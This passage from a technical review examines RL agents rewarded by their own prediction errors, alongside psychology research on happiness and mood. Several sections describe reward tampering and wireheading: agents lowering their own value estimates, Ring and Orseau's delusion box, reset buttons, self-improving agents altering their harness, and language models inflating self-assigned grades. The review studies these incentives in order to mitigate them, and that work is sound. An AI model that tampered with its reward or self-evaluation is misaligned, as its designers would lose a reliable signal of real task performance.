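Here the agent arrives in $s$ at time $t$ and in $s'$ at time $t'$. For any fixed sequence of states and actions, the shaped return equals the ordinary return minus $\Phi(s_0,t_0)$, so the best policy stays the same however the potential changes over time.

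The ordinary TD error does not meet this condition when the critic is learning, because it takes both estimates from the same version of the critic. An agent could meet it by saving the estimate it used on arrival and subtracting that number on departure. In the forgetting loop, the agent would receive 9 on entering $s_1$ and −10 on leaving, even if the critic had since forgotten its estimate of 10.

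Devlin and Kudenko proved that an agent can converge even if its potential never does, contrary to what some researchers had argued, and tested agents with random potentials that kept changing. With a single agent, a changing potential affects exploration but not the policy the agent eventually learns. However, Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial action values no longer holds, because a value set at the start cannot reflect later changes in the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to keep improving its potential throughout training.

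Saving the arrival estimate removes the reward for revising expectations partway through, but the agent still benefits from having expected little at the start, through the term $-\hat V_0(s_0)$.

### Deliberate pessimism

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat the TD error as an agent's happiness and ask how an agent could increase its own. One answer is to fix the estimate for every situation at a constant $c$ below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\min}$ is the smallest possible reward. No policy can do worse than this threshold, and every error is positive:

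$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma c - c = r_{t+1} - (1-\gamma)c > r_{t+1} - r_{\min} \ge 0$$

If rewards range from −1 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the threshold is −10. An agent that fixes its estimate at −20 gets an error of $r_{t+1} + 2$ on each step, which is at least 1 even for the worst reward.

Daswani and Leike object that this agent would not take any sensible actions, and that pessimism discourages exploration. The objection is right for an agent that chooses actions by comparing value estimates, because its estimates are all the same. It does not hold for a separate policy that maximises the sum of errors. That sum is the return plus 20, so maximising it also maximises the return.

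When the agent can also choose the constant, it can raise its score more by lowering its estimate than by improving at the task. In this example, the returns of the best and worst policies differ by at most 20, while lowering the estimate by 1,000 adds 1,000 to the score.

Pessimism about particular actions can even reduce an agent's positive errors. In another of their examples, with $\gamma = 0.5$, an agent can stay put for no reward or accept a reward of −1 to move to a state that gives a reward of 2 on every later step. All its estimates start near zero. If it slightly underrates the move, it never tries it, and its errors remain zero. If it slightly overrates the move, it gets one error of about −1, then positive errors that start near 2 and shrink as the critic learns.

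Daswani and Leike conclude that an agent that explicitly maximises its own happiness is "no longer a reinforcement learner". They would rather hold the learning algorithm fixed and look for environments that make the agent happy. Their conclusion is too strong for an agent whose estimate is frozen, but it fits an agent that can set its own expectations.

### Hidden and revealed incentives

An agent may have an incentive to manipulate its own expectations but never learn to do so. The actor's update treats $\delta$ as a fixed number and does not calculate how it would change if the critic's parameters were different, so the actor has no direct way of learning to sabotage the critic. Trial and error could still lead the agent to a habit that exploits the incentive, such as waiting in a state whose value the critic overestimates, but only if the opportunity kept recurring. Usually it would not,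 because the critic's estimate would already be lower on the next visit.

An outer loop that compared whole learners by their total TD error would select for low initial estimates and forgetful critics, even though no individual learner could discover that these raise its score.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this effect of outer loops in a related problem, where learners can improve their performance by changing the data they will receive later. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, even with enough capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward or loss stays the same.

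One of their tests is a prediction problem with two random targets, both averaging zero. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one target removes the randomness from the other on the next step. A learner can therefore accept a larger error now to make the future easier to predict. The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

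| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1 on the next step. The agent has a discount factor of zero, so it should ignore that loss and defect.

Ordinary gradient-based learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed, giving up present performance to improve future performance. More frequent replacement also raised the failure rate.

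A longer time horizon explains only part of this, because some populations cooperated even when replacement took place after every step. The proposed explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it looks successful when learners are compared. In a control experiment that supports this explanation, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent tends to repeat itself, it mostly sees cooperation rewarded with 0 and defection with −0.5, and its estimates for the two actions can stay almost equal.

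The third experiment simulated a news recommender whose choices changed users' interests and which users returned. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also shifted users' interests and the mix of users faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused less change below 60% accuracy and more above it, so only fairly capable learners exploited the incentive.

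As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner would not benefit from its own earlier investment. This brought failures in the two simple tests close to the ordinary level, although populations of 10 learners with replacement after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation did not work well in the recommender simulation. It would also be a poor defence against self-made TD errors, because a learner that has lowered its own estimates carries them into the next environment.

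### Reward tampering and today's reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that influence the process that computes their reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that reaches it. If an agent's reward is its TD error, the critic is part of the reward function, so an agent that deliberately lowers the critic's value estimates is tampering with the reward function.

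Their main example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Walking past a user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two other tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An optimal standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

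To remedy this, Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that the agent judge all future states by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. The agent then gains nothing, by its current reward function, from making a future one more generous. However, its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then, and its behaviour depends on whether it plans for that. An agent that plans for the change will protect its current function, so in the example it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as though its function will never change neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up gathering diamonds. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of Sarsa may naturally behave like the first agent, and off-policy methods such as Q-learning like the second.

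Gershman's assumption that $\hat V$ is frozen while the errors accumulate is the same remedy in another setting. The choice between the two ways of planning makes no difference on a single task, but it matters when the agent chooses between goals. The earlier goal B has a true value of 8 and an estimate of 4, so its expected surprise is 4. By the agent's present estimates, every future attempt at B is worth the same 4, but practice will raise the estimate and the agent will later lose interest. An agent that planned for this would have a reason to stop its critic from learning, whereas one that ignored it would practise B and then move on, as Gershman intends.

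*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a practical version of this principle. The method treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent's values. It trains two copies of the learner, one with the new experience and one without it, and runs both in simulated episodes. A frozen version of the agent's current reward model and value estimate scores the results. The agent keeps the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

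The test environments included a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to +10. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards, while the protected learners performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs initial data free of exploits, since otherwise the agent has no sound values to protect. In most experiments, it also simulated the future using the environment's true dynamics, which an agent outside a test would have to learn.

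The method saves computation by running its check only when a reward differs enough from the agent's prediction. A large unexpected reward therefore triggers the check, whereas an agent that maximised signed errors would seek that reward out.

### The delusion box

An agent can also change what it observes instead of changing its estimates. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau described a hypothetical "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors, which the agent can program to replace its observations with anything it likes. They considered idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and some of their arguments were informal, so their results concern what each goal favours, not what a trained network would do.

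Once a reward-seeking agent is confident enough that the box exists, it programs the box to show the maximum reward forever. A probability of two thirds is enough if rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent could expect 0.5 per step without the box. A goal-seeking agent, whose objective is to observe that it has achieved something, programs the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each correct prediction, uses the box to replace its observations of the world with a sequence it can easily predict.

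The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one of the four that does not consistently use the box. It tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as it can, and it learns nothing about the world beyond the box from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau also describe a related surprise-seeking agent, which scores a point for each wrong prediction and likewise cannot satisfy its objective by using the box.

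Not every agent that values surprise has this protection. An agent that maximises signed TD errors with a frozen estimate ranks policies exactly as a reward-seeker does. It counts false rewards the same as real ones, so it would also use the box.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. The reward-seeker has to keep its program intact to go on using the box, and under some conditions its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. The prediction-seeker faces a harder choice because it needs real observations to notice threats, but these lead to prediction errors.

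### Agents with a reset action

In recent experiments, trained agents have a simple way to change their own signal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) uses a reward based on three needs that grow over time, which the agent relieves by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. The drive $D$ is the sum of the squared needs, and the agent's intrinsic reward at each step is the fall in drive, $D_t - D_{t+1}$. These differences telescope too, so no policy can collect more than the initial drive of 0.75 in an episode.

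The agents also received an ordinary reward for completing a task in a small grid world, where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In some runs, they could also press a button that set all three needs to zero. Because of the limit, pressing the button repeatedly could earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing it once or twice and then completing the task.

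PPO nevertheless learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, it learned in none of 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it. The agents with the button earned about 0.7 per episode, close to the limit. Their actions remained almost random, and when needs grew slowly they pressed the button less often than a random policy would, so they had not simply learned to press it constantly. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task. The agents likely failed because their needs were already near zero, so picking up the key or opening the door brought little further reward to guide them.

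In one set of runs, 11 of 20 succeeded with the task reward alone, but only 1 of 20 succeeded with the intrinsic reward and the button added. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, all 20 succeeded; with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 did. A telescoping sum limits what the best policy can gain from tampering, but it does not guarantee that a learner will find that policy.

The same problem appeared without the button when needs grew quickly. Some agents repeatedly dropped and picked up the key, which relieved one need while the other two stayed high. At the fastest growth rate, their average intrinsic return was between −1.54 and −1.27, so they lost reward overall by pursuing the steps in the cycle that gave positive reward. This behavior persisted in only one of the two tasks, and only when the training software rescaled advantages.

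*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used an outer loop to choose the intrinsic reward. Two search methods used 1,560 training runs to look for needs and weights that helped agents succeed at two tasks. The reward chosen by one method also improved learning on a third task not used in the search. Adding a free reset button then reduced average success over training on one of the original tasks from 0.829 to 0.136. The outer loop selected for task success rather than intrinsic reward, so it did not favour tampering, but it also could not select against an exploit that was unavailable during the search.

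Outer loops can preserve tampering as well as overlook it. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite the software around them and warns that altered components carry over to later versions, where the damage can accumulate. Agents can also tamper with the signal without access to code. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) found that when two language models' self-assigned grades determined their reward, the models gave themselves higher grades without matching gains in accuracy.

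## Reward measured against expectation in models of happiness and mood

Humans may be agents whose rewards depend on their own predictions. This idea comes largely from recordings of dopamine neurons, which Schultz, Dayan and Montague interpreted in 1997 as encoding a signed prediction error. The neurons fire more when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead, and they fire less if the reward doesn't arrive. The recordings suggest that brains learn from something like the TD error, but an animal can learn from a signal without wanting it. To find out whether people also value prediction errors, psychologists have mostly asked them how they feel.

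### Happiness ratings in a gambling task

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave 26 people 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three trials, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. They earned £28.51 on average, but their mean rating was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference small enough to be chance. Recent events explained the ratings better than total earnings did:

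$$\text{Happiness}_t = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{t}\kappa^{t-j}\big[w_1 C_j + w_2 E_j + w_3 (R_j - E_j)\big]$$

Here $C_j$ is the certain reward, if the person chose it. If the person gambled instead, $E_j$ is the gamble's average payoff and $R_j$ is its outcome, so $R_j - E_j$ is the prediction error. The forgetting factor $\kappa$ averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a pound won just now.

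For standardised ratings from this experiment, the weights were 0.52 for certain reward, 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for prediction error. Together, the two gamble terms give

$$0.35\,E + 0.8\,(R - E) = 0.8\,R - 0.45\,E$$

If the weights on expectation and prediction error were equal, the expectation would cancel, as intermediate estimates do in a sum of TD errors, and only the outcome would matter. Because the error has the larger weight, a high expectation lowers happiness overall. Getting nothing lowers happiness by 0.45 if the alternative was winning £2, and raises it by 0.45 if the alternative was losing £2.

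Rutledge and colleagues suggest that an airline could exploit this by warning of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay before announcing a delay of one hour. If each hour counts as a loss of 1, these weights give +0.55 for a warned passenger and −0.8 for one who expected no delay. But the warned passenger feels worse while waiting for the announcement, which limits the benefit of low expectations.

Rutledge and colleagues then repeated the task in a phone app with 18,420 unpaid players, who each made 30 choices for points. They divided the players into 92 groups. All three weights were positive in every group, and the weight on expected value was lower than the weight on prediction error in all but one. According to FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications, a preregistered 2021 study by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly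 confirmed the results.

The best evidence that expectations matter separately from rewards comes from a laboratory version that hid the outcomes of half the gambles. Choosing a gamble with a high average payoff made the 21 participants happier even when they never learned the result. When they did learn it, their happiness rose with the reward and fell with the expectation. However, the equation fitted only slightly better than one that replaced the prediction error with the gamble's reward (median $r^2$ of 0.43 against 0.39).

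In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The players could see the prize for each car, which varied at random, but had to learn each car's chance of winning. Their happiness was more closely related to errors in predicting whether the car would win than to errors in predicting the reward, which also depended on the size of the prize. Only the first kind of error helped them predict later races. An agent designed to value what these players felt would therefore need a reward based on the errors it learns from, which are not always errors in predicting reward.

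Gershman cites the 2014 study as support for the idea that people value prediction errors for their own sake. The ratings fit that idea, but the participants were choosing between sums of money, and the study did not test whether they would give up money for a pleasant surprise.

### Happiness as the TD error

Daswani and Leike defined an agent's happiness as its TD error for a formal reason. Adding 100 to every reward in an endless task does not change the best way to act, but it would make an agent much happier if happiness were defined as reward. The TD error stays the same once the value estimates have adjusted. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes the size of the error but not its sign, so the definition can be used to determine whether an agent is happy, but not which of two agents is happier.

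They divide the error into two parts, where $E$ is the agent's own expectation before the step:

$$\delta_t = \underbrace{r_{t+1} - E[r_{t+1}]}_{\text{payout}} + \gamma\,\underbrace{\big(\hat V(s_{t+1}) - E[\hat V(s_{t+1})]\big)}_{\text{good news}}$$

In their example, a passenger on a budget airline receives a free drink just as the intercom announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a positive payout, but the news is so bad that the passenger is unhappy overall. For the same reason, an agent can be unhappy while its rewards rise. For example, a volunteer in a drug trial feels more pleasure with every injection, but the increasing pleasure is growing evidence that the volunteer is receiving the harmful drug and not the placebo.

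Each part has two possible sources, luck and pessimism. Suppose an agent's reward is the roll of a fair die, which averages 3.5, but the agent believes the average is 2.5. A roll of six exceeds the agent's expectation by 3.5, of which 2.5 is luck and 1 is pessimism. Luck averages zero over many rolls, and an agent that knows its true environment is not pessimistic. Daswani and Leike prove that such an agent's expected happiness is therefore zero under any policy. They connect this result to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people to return to their usual level of happiness after events such as a marriage or a lottery win. The result does not explain why some people's usual level is higher than others'.

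An agent's average happiness can also be negative. If the agent has learned the values of the best policy but keeps following another, its expected happiness is zero or negative, because its actions turn out, on average, no better than it estimated and often worse. In the grid with the cliff, a Q-learning agent's average happiness would be negative for as long as it kept making random moves, whereas Sarsa's estimates already account for those moves.

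Daswani and Leike tested the definition on 17,658 of the app's players, assuming that each player expected future rewards to match the average so far. Its predictions had a mean correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge's equation and 0.59 for a discounted sum of past rewards that ignored expectations. Daswani and Leike call the comparison inconclusive. The average trial was worth 5.5 points, while a single outcome could be as large as 220, so rewards and surprises were almost the same. Their definition was also at a disadvantage because they derived it before looking at the data, whereas Rutledge and colleagues had fitted their three weights to human ratings. Making losses count for more than gains raised their definition's correlation to 0.60.

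*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) extends the idea to imagined events. In this theory, joy is a positive TD error and distress is a negative one, while hope and fear are the errors an agent produces by simulating what might happen next. When a child looks into a ravine, the parent feels fear because they imagine a fall, but the child does not think ahead and so feels none.

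### Simulated agents with expectations and aspirations

If satisfaction fades so reliably, it may have some use. To test this, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave Q-learning agents a reward with three parts:

$$f = w_1\, r + w_2\,\big(r - \hat Q(s,a)\big) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

The first part is the task reward. The second subtracts the agent's current estimate for the action it took, and the third subtracts a fixed aspiration level $\rho$. All three weights lie between 0 and 1. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that collected the most task reward, and treated $f$ as a simple measure of the agent's happiness.

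The expectation term is not a TD error, because it compares a single reward with an estimate of the whole return and leaves out the value of the next state. It therefore does not cancel over a sequence of steps. Substituting $f$ into the Q-learning update shows what it does instead. With the aspiration term left out, the error becomes

$$(w_1+w_2)\,r + \gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a') - (1+w_2)\,\hat Q(s,a)$$

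This is $1+w_2$ times the error of an ordinary Q-learner with rescaled rewards and a discount factor of $\gamma/(1+w_2)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w_2 = 1$, the agent's learning steps are twice as large and its discount factor is about 0.5. Adding expectations therefore makes the agent adapt faster but plan less far ahead, which can change which policy is best.

The aspiration term encourages exploration. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty location gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent soon values it below places it has not tried and moves on. In an endless task with a fixed aspiration level, this effect can be reduced to starting with optimistic value estimates, although Dubey and colleagues report that it cannot. Subtracting the aspiration level $\rho$ from every reward leads to the same choices as keeping the rewards and starting every action value at $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ instead of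 zero. The method may still be a convenient way to set that optimism.

The agents lived in grid worlds with food worth 1, poison worth −1 and traps that were hard to leave. In some worlds, they could stay at the food; in others, eating moved them to a random place. The table gives the average task reward that the best-tuned agent of each type collected.

| World | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
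|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, can stay at food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7 × 7, moved after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7, food changes place | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13, moved after eating | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

Most of the gain came from the aspiration level. Expectations helped mainly when the food moved, since an agent with a lower estimate for the old location gave up on it sooner. In the four-location version of this world, staying at the food was worth 100 to the standard agent and only 1.04 to the agent with both extra terms.

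In the large world, the expectation term also corrected a fault of the aspiration term. Agents with aspirations alone had to revisit empty locations after every meal, and they came to value those locations so poorly that they avoided the food. One agent took three steps to reach food in an adjacent cell. The expectation term prevented this because a reward of zero is better than expected when the estimate is negative.

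High aspirations made the agent dissatisfied. In a task with ten options that gave almost the same reward, an aspiration level of 3.5 did not increase the agent's total reward, which was 4,786, against 4,792 for the standard agent. Even the best option gave an average reward of 1, so the agent typically fell about 2.5 short of its aspiration. When rewards drifted constantly, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration level at every step. This increased the total from 32,220 to 34,609, but the agent's own measure of happiness kept falling. An agent with low aspirations can instead be content without ever finding food, because at a level of −0.1 it gets a reward of 0.1 for visiting an empty location.

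Dubey and colleagues speculate that people overconsume for similar reasons, and that habits of comparison may be hard to change if they once helped people learn. Their simulations do not test this, because consumption never depletes any resource. Their agents' advantage over standard agents is also partly due to how poorly random exploration works. In a stationary task with ten clearly different options, an agent with a rising aspiration level collected a total reward of 4,796 and one with a fixed level collected 4,649, but an agent using a standard exploration method that favours options with uncertain payoffs collected 4,876.

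### When mood changes the reward

In Dubey's agents, a higher expectation reduces the reward, which keeps the estimate from rising too far. Mood can have the opposite effect, because good surprises make later rewards seem larger.

In *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, Eldar and Niv (2015) had 56 people play two games in which they learned which slot machines paid most often. Between the games, each participant won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune. At the end, participants chose between machines from the first and second games that had similar chances of paying. Among people whose questionnaire answers suggested unstable moods, those who had won on the wheel preferred machines from the second game, and those who had lost preferred machines from the first. People with stable moods showed no such bias. The wheel's outcome did not change anyone's estimates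 of how often the machines paid, which suggests that it changed how much a win seemed to be worth.

In Eldar and Niv's model, mood $m$ lies between −1 and 1 and scales the reward $r$ that the agent perceives, while $v$ is its estimate of that reward:

$$\delta = r f^{m} - v, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \eta_v\,\delta, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \eta_h(\delta - h), \qquad m = \tanh(h)$$

The quantity $h$ is a running average of recent prediction errors, and $\eta_v$ and $\eta_h$ are step sizes. The feedback parameter $f$ sets how mood affects perceived reward. When $f = 1$, mood has no effect. When $f = 1.2$, a reward of 10 seems like 12 in the best mood and about 8.3 in the worst. When $f$ is below 1, good moods make rewards seem smaller.

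Eldar and Niv simulated an agent that received a reward of 10 every time, with both step sizes at 0.1. The agent's estimate of the reward soon settled at 10 with $f = 1$, but never settled with $f = 1.2$. With $f = 1.2$, the first good surprises improved the agent's mood, which made the reward seem larger and pushed the estimate above 10. As the agent's mood faded, the same reward became a disappointment, and the cycle reversed.

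For small step sizes, such cycles persist when $f$ exceeds roughly $e^{(1+\eta_v/\eta_h)/r}$, which is about 1.2 in this example. The threshold is lower for larger rewards and for agents whose moods change faster relative to their estimates. An agent that starts with the correct estimate and a neutral mood stays there until an unexpected outcome occurs.

In the experiment, people with less stable moods tended to have higher fitted values of $f$, but the correlation was only 0.30. The experiment included just one large surprise, so the repeated cycles come from the simulation. Eldar and Niv call for long-term studies of patients to test whether this feedback causes the mood swings of bipolar disorder.

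In moderation, the feedback may help an agent learn. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes an animal that finds more fruit than expected on several trees because spring is coming. Its good mood makes the next fruit seem better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations for the remaining trees faster and catches up with the change. The theory could also explain persistent low mood. An agent that learns less from bad surprises than from good ones becomes too optimistic, and ordinary outcomes then keep disappointing it.

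### Improving sequences and unwelcome information

If people maximise prediction errors, this should also affect their choices. Gershman points to findings that people usually prefer discomfort that decreases over time and payments that increase, even when the total payment is lower. The proposed explanation is that before an agent reaches its goal, the TD error is approximately the rate at which estimated value rises.

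With a frozen estimate, though, expected prediction error is the return minus a constant, so it cannot favour the increasing sequence, which has the lower return. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 5.23 for payments of 1, 2 and 3, and 5.61 for payments of 3, 2 and 1. The explanation works if expectations adapt during the sequence. Someone who first expects 2, and then expects each payment to equal the previous one, has surprises of −1, 1 and 1 with the increasing sequence and 1, −1 and −1 with the decreasing one. The discounted sum of these surprises is 0.71 for the increasing sequence and −0.71 for the decreasing one.

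Gershman also uses expected prediction error to explain why people avoid some information. People at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. By Gershman's own formula, $V^\pi - \hat V$, expected prediction error is negative when value estimates are too optimistic. Gershman mistakenly writes that it is positive, so agents avoid information that would reduce the optimism. The same discussion ends with a better explanation, that an agent that expects disappointment should put it off, while one that expects good surprises should want them early.

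Delaying bad news helps only if a person discounts prediction errors more steeply than rewards. Suppose someone expects a payment of 10 in ten steps that will never come. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the expectation is worth about 3.5 now, so learning the truth immediately produces an error of −3.5. Waiting produces an error of −10 in ten steps, which is also worth −3.5 now at the same discount factor. With a factor of 0.8 for errors, the later error counts for only −1.1, so avoiding the news is better. If the payment of 10 is unexpected, the signs reverse and early news is better.

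Animals sometimes give up food for information. Gershman describes a 1974 experiment by Kendall in which pigeons could choose an option that always led to food or one that did so half the time. They preferred the second, but only if coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the delay between light and food makes the birds' value estimates too low, so the informative option produces positive prediction errors on average. That could explain the choice if the birds underestimated only the uncertain option, but the sure option also had a light before the food, and the same delay should lower its estimate too.

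Recordings from dopamine neurons give the idea some support. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka found in 2009 that these cells responded more to informative cues than to uninformative ones, and that the size of the difference predicted how strongly an animal preferred the informative cues. Gershman acknowledges that these findings do not establish that the prediction errors caused the preference.

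## Seeking large value errors of either sign

A negative TD error reveals a faulty value estimate just as well as a positive one. If the aim is to find where the critic is wrong, the sign of the error may not matter, and several exploration methods reward only its size. Ignoring the sign also removes the cancellation that linked the sum of errors to the return.

### Unsigned errors on the loop

In the reward-free loop between $s_0$ and $s_1$, with frozen estimates of 0 and 10, the errors of 9 and −10 cancelled after discounting. Without their signs, each lap is worth

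$$9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 18$$

and looping forever is worth about 95, in a world that contains no reward.

If the critic keeps learning, it corrects its estimates, and the agent soon gains much less from the loop. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the errors have sizes 9 and 5.95 on the first lap and 1.82 and 2.15 on the second. The agent has spent its time where its estimates were least consistent, which is a reasonable way to explore.

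The incentive does not fade when rewards are random. If a lever gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability, like the random exit in the corridor, the error stays at 10 in size however much the critic learns. Pulling the lever forever is therefore worth 100 to an agent that seeks unsigned errors.

Gershman raises a different objection, that an agent seeking errors of both signs may spend a lot of time in aversive states. Suppose the critic predicts 0 for two exits, but one gives a reward of 5 and the other a reward of $-10$. An agent that seeks signed errors takes the first exit, and one that seeks unsigned errors takes the second. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one visit to the second exit reduces the size of its error from 10 to 5, and the agent seeking unsigned errors then has equal reason to take either exit.

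### QXplore

One way to limit the damage is to let a separate policy seek the errors. Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL*, built the two-learner system mentioned earlier, which is called QXplore. The learner for the task reward holds action values $Q$, and the exploring learner holds a second set, $Q_x$, for the reward

$$r_x = \big|\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big|$$

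The two learners, $Q$ and $Q_x$, act in separate copies of the environment and store their experience separately. Each draws 75% of every training batch from its own store and 25% from the other's. The system recomputes the errors from the current $Q$ for each batch rather than reusing those from when the experience was collected. Training then reduces $Q$'s errors on the batch, while $Q_x$ learns which actions lead to large errors.

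Sharing the data lets $Q$ learn from rewards that only the exploring policy has found. The two value functions are separate, so the error reward never enters $Q$'s estimates and nobody has to choose a weight between task reward and exploration.

When every reward is the same, QXplore relies on its neural networks' imperfect generalisation to drive exploration. If every step gives a reward of $C$, the correct value is $C/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere, and a critic that has learned this perfectly leaves no TD errors to seek. However, when Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained small networks to output zero on two short intervals, the outputs strayed from zero between the intervals and beyond their ends. Unfamiliar states therefore tend to produce larger TD errors, and the agent falls back on seeking novelty. If the networks were replaced by a table of action values that all start at zero, there would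 be no errors to follow until the agent found its first reward by chance.

In this fallback mode, QXplore should behave much like random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the two methods on several tasks, with five runs of each. In one task, a simulated two-legged runner receives no reward until it has moved 5 units forward, which takes several hundred steps. The two methods performed about equally well on this task.

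QXplore did much better than RND on three tasks where a robot arm had to push, slide or lift an object to a target that changed from episode to episode. RND made progress only on pushing, the easiest of the three. This is probably because novelty is the same wherever the target is, while TD errors depend on how the target relates to the reward.

QXplore also had a large advantage in a version of the running task with a trap. The runner gets 0 per step within 1 unit of the start, −1 per step outside that range, and 100 per step once it has moved 5 units forward. An agent that avoids bad surprises would turn back at the first −1, but the unexpected penalty leads QXplore to explore further, towards the reward of 100. On the Atari games Pong and Gravitar, QXplore matched both RND and ordinary random exploration after 25 million steps, and it did modestly better on Venture.

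On the original running task, QXplore reached an average reward of 100 in 3,400 episodes, while the fastest earlier method tested took 4,520. The earlier methods used a different underlying learning algorithm, so QXplore's faster learning may not be due to the TD errors. The ablations, which changed one part of QXplore at a time on the same task, are more informative.

| Change to QXplore | Result |
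|---|---|
| One policy pursues both objectives | Found reward quickly but settled at a lower level |
| Errors in predicting only the next reward | Never found reward |
| RND's novelty reward in place of TD errors | Found reward too rarely to learn the task |
| Signed TD errors | Learned the task but performed much worse |

An error in predicting the next reward appears only at the step where the reward arrives. A TD error can also appear on the steps leading up to it, as the critic's updates carry information about the reward backwards, so it can guide the explorer towards the reward. With RND's reward, the exploring policy went in both directions equally often, whereas the normal version favoured the direction where it had found reward.

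The result for signed errors needs some care, because these errors come from action values. Write $\Phi(s)$ for the highest action value in state $s$. The signed error is then

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - Q(s,a) = \big[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + \big[\Phi(s) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The first bracket is the task reward with potential-based shaping. The second is never negative and rewards actions that the critic rates below the best one. So the exploring policy does not simply maximise return, even when the errors keep their signs and the critic is frozen. If $Q$ were perfect, for example, every policy would score zero on average.

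Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the signed version did worse because a network's errors in unfamiliar states can fall on either side of zero. Some unfamiliar states would then repel the agent. This explanation fits a task with almost no reward to guide the critic, but it doesn't show that unsigned errors are better in general. They expect unsigned errors to be inefficient where many states carry large penalties that have nothing to do with where the rewards are, and they suggest signed errors for tasks in which failures do real harm. (An earlier method by Gehring and Precup penalised the absolute TD error to keep agents in states they understood.)

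### Hovering at the reward threshold

Late in training on the running task, the exploring policy stopped collecting as much reward as it could. It had already learned to run past the 5-unit mark, and the other policy did so reliably. But the exploring policy began stopping just short of the mark, or crossing it and then running backwards over it. Both behaviours reduced its reward and increased the TD error.

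The states near the mark were no longer novel, so an agent seeking novelty would have had no reason to stay there. The error probably stayed large because the reward changes abruptly at the mark, which is hard for a smooth network to fit, and because the exploring policy took actions that were rare in $Q$'s training data, such as braking at the last moment.

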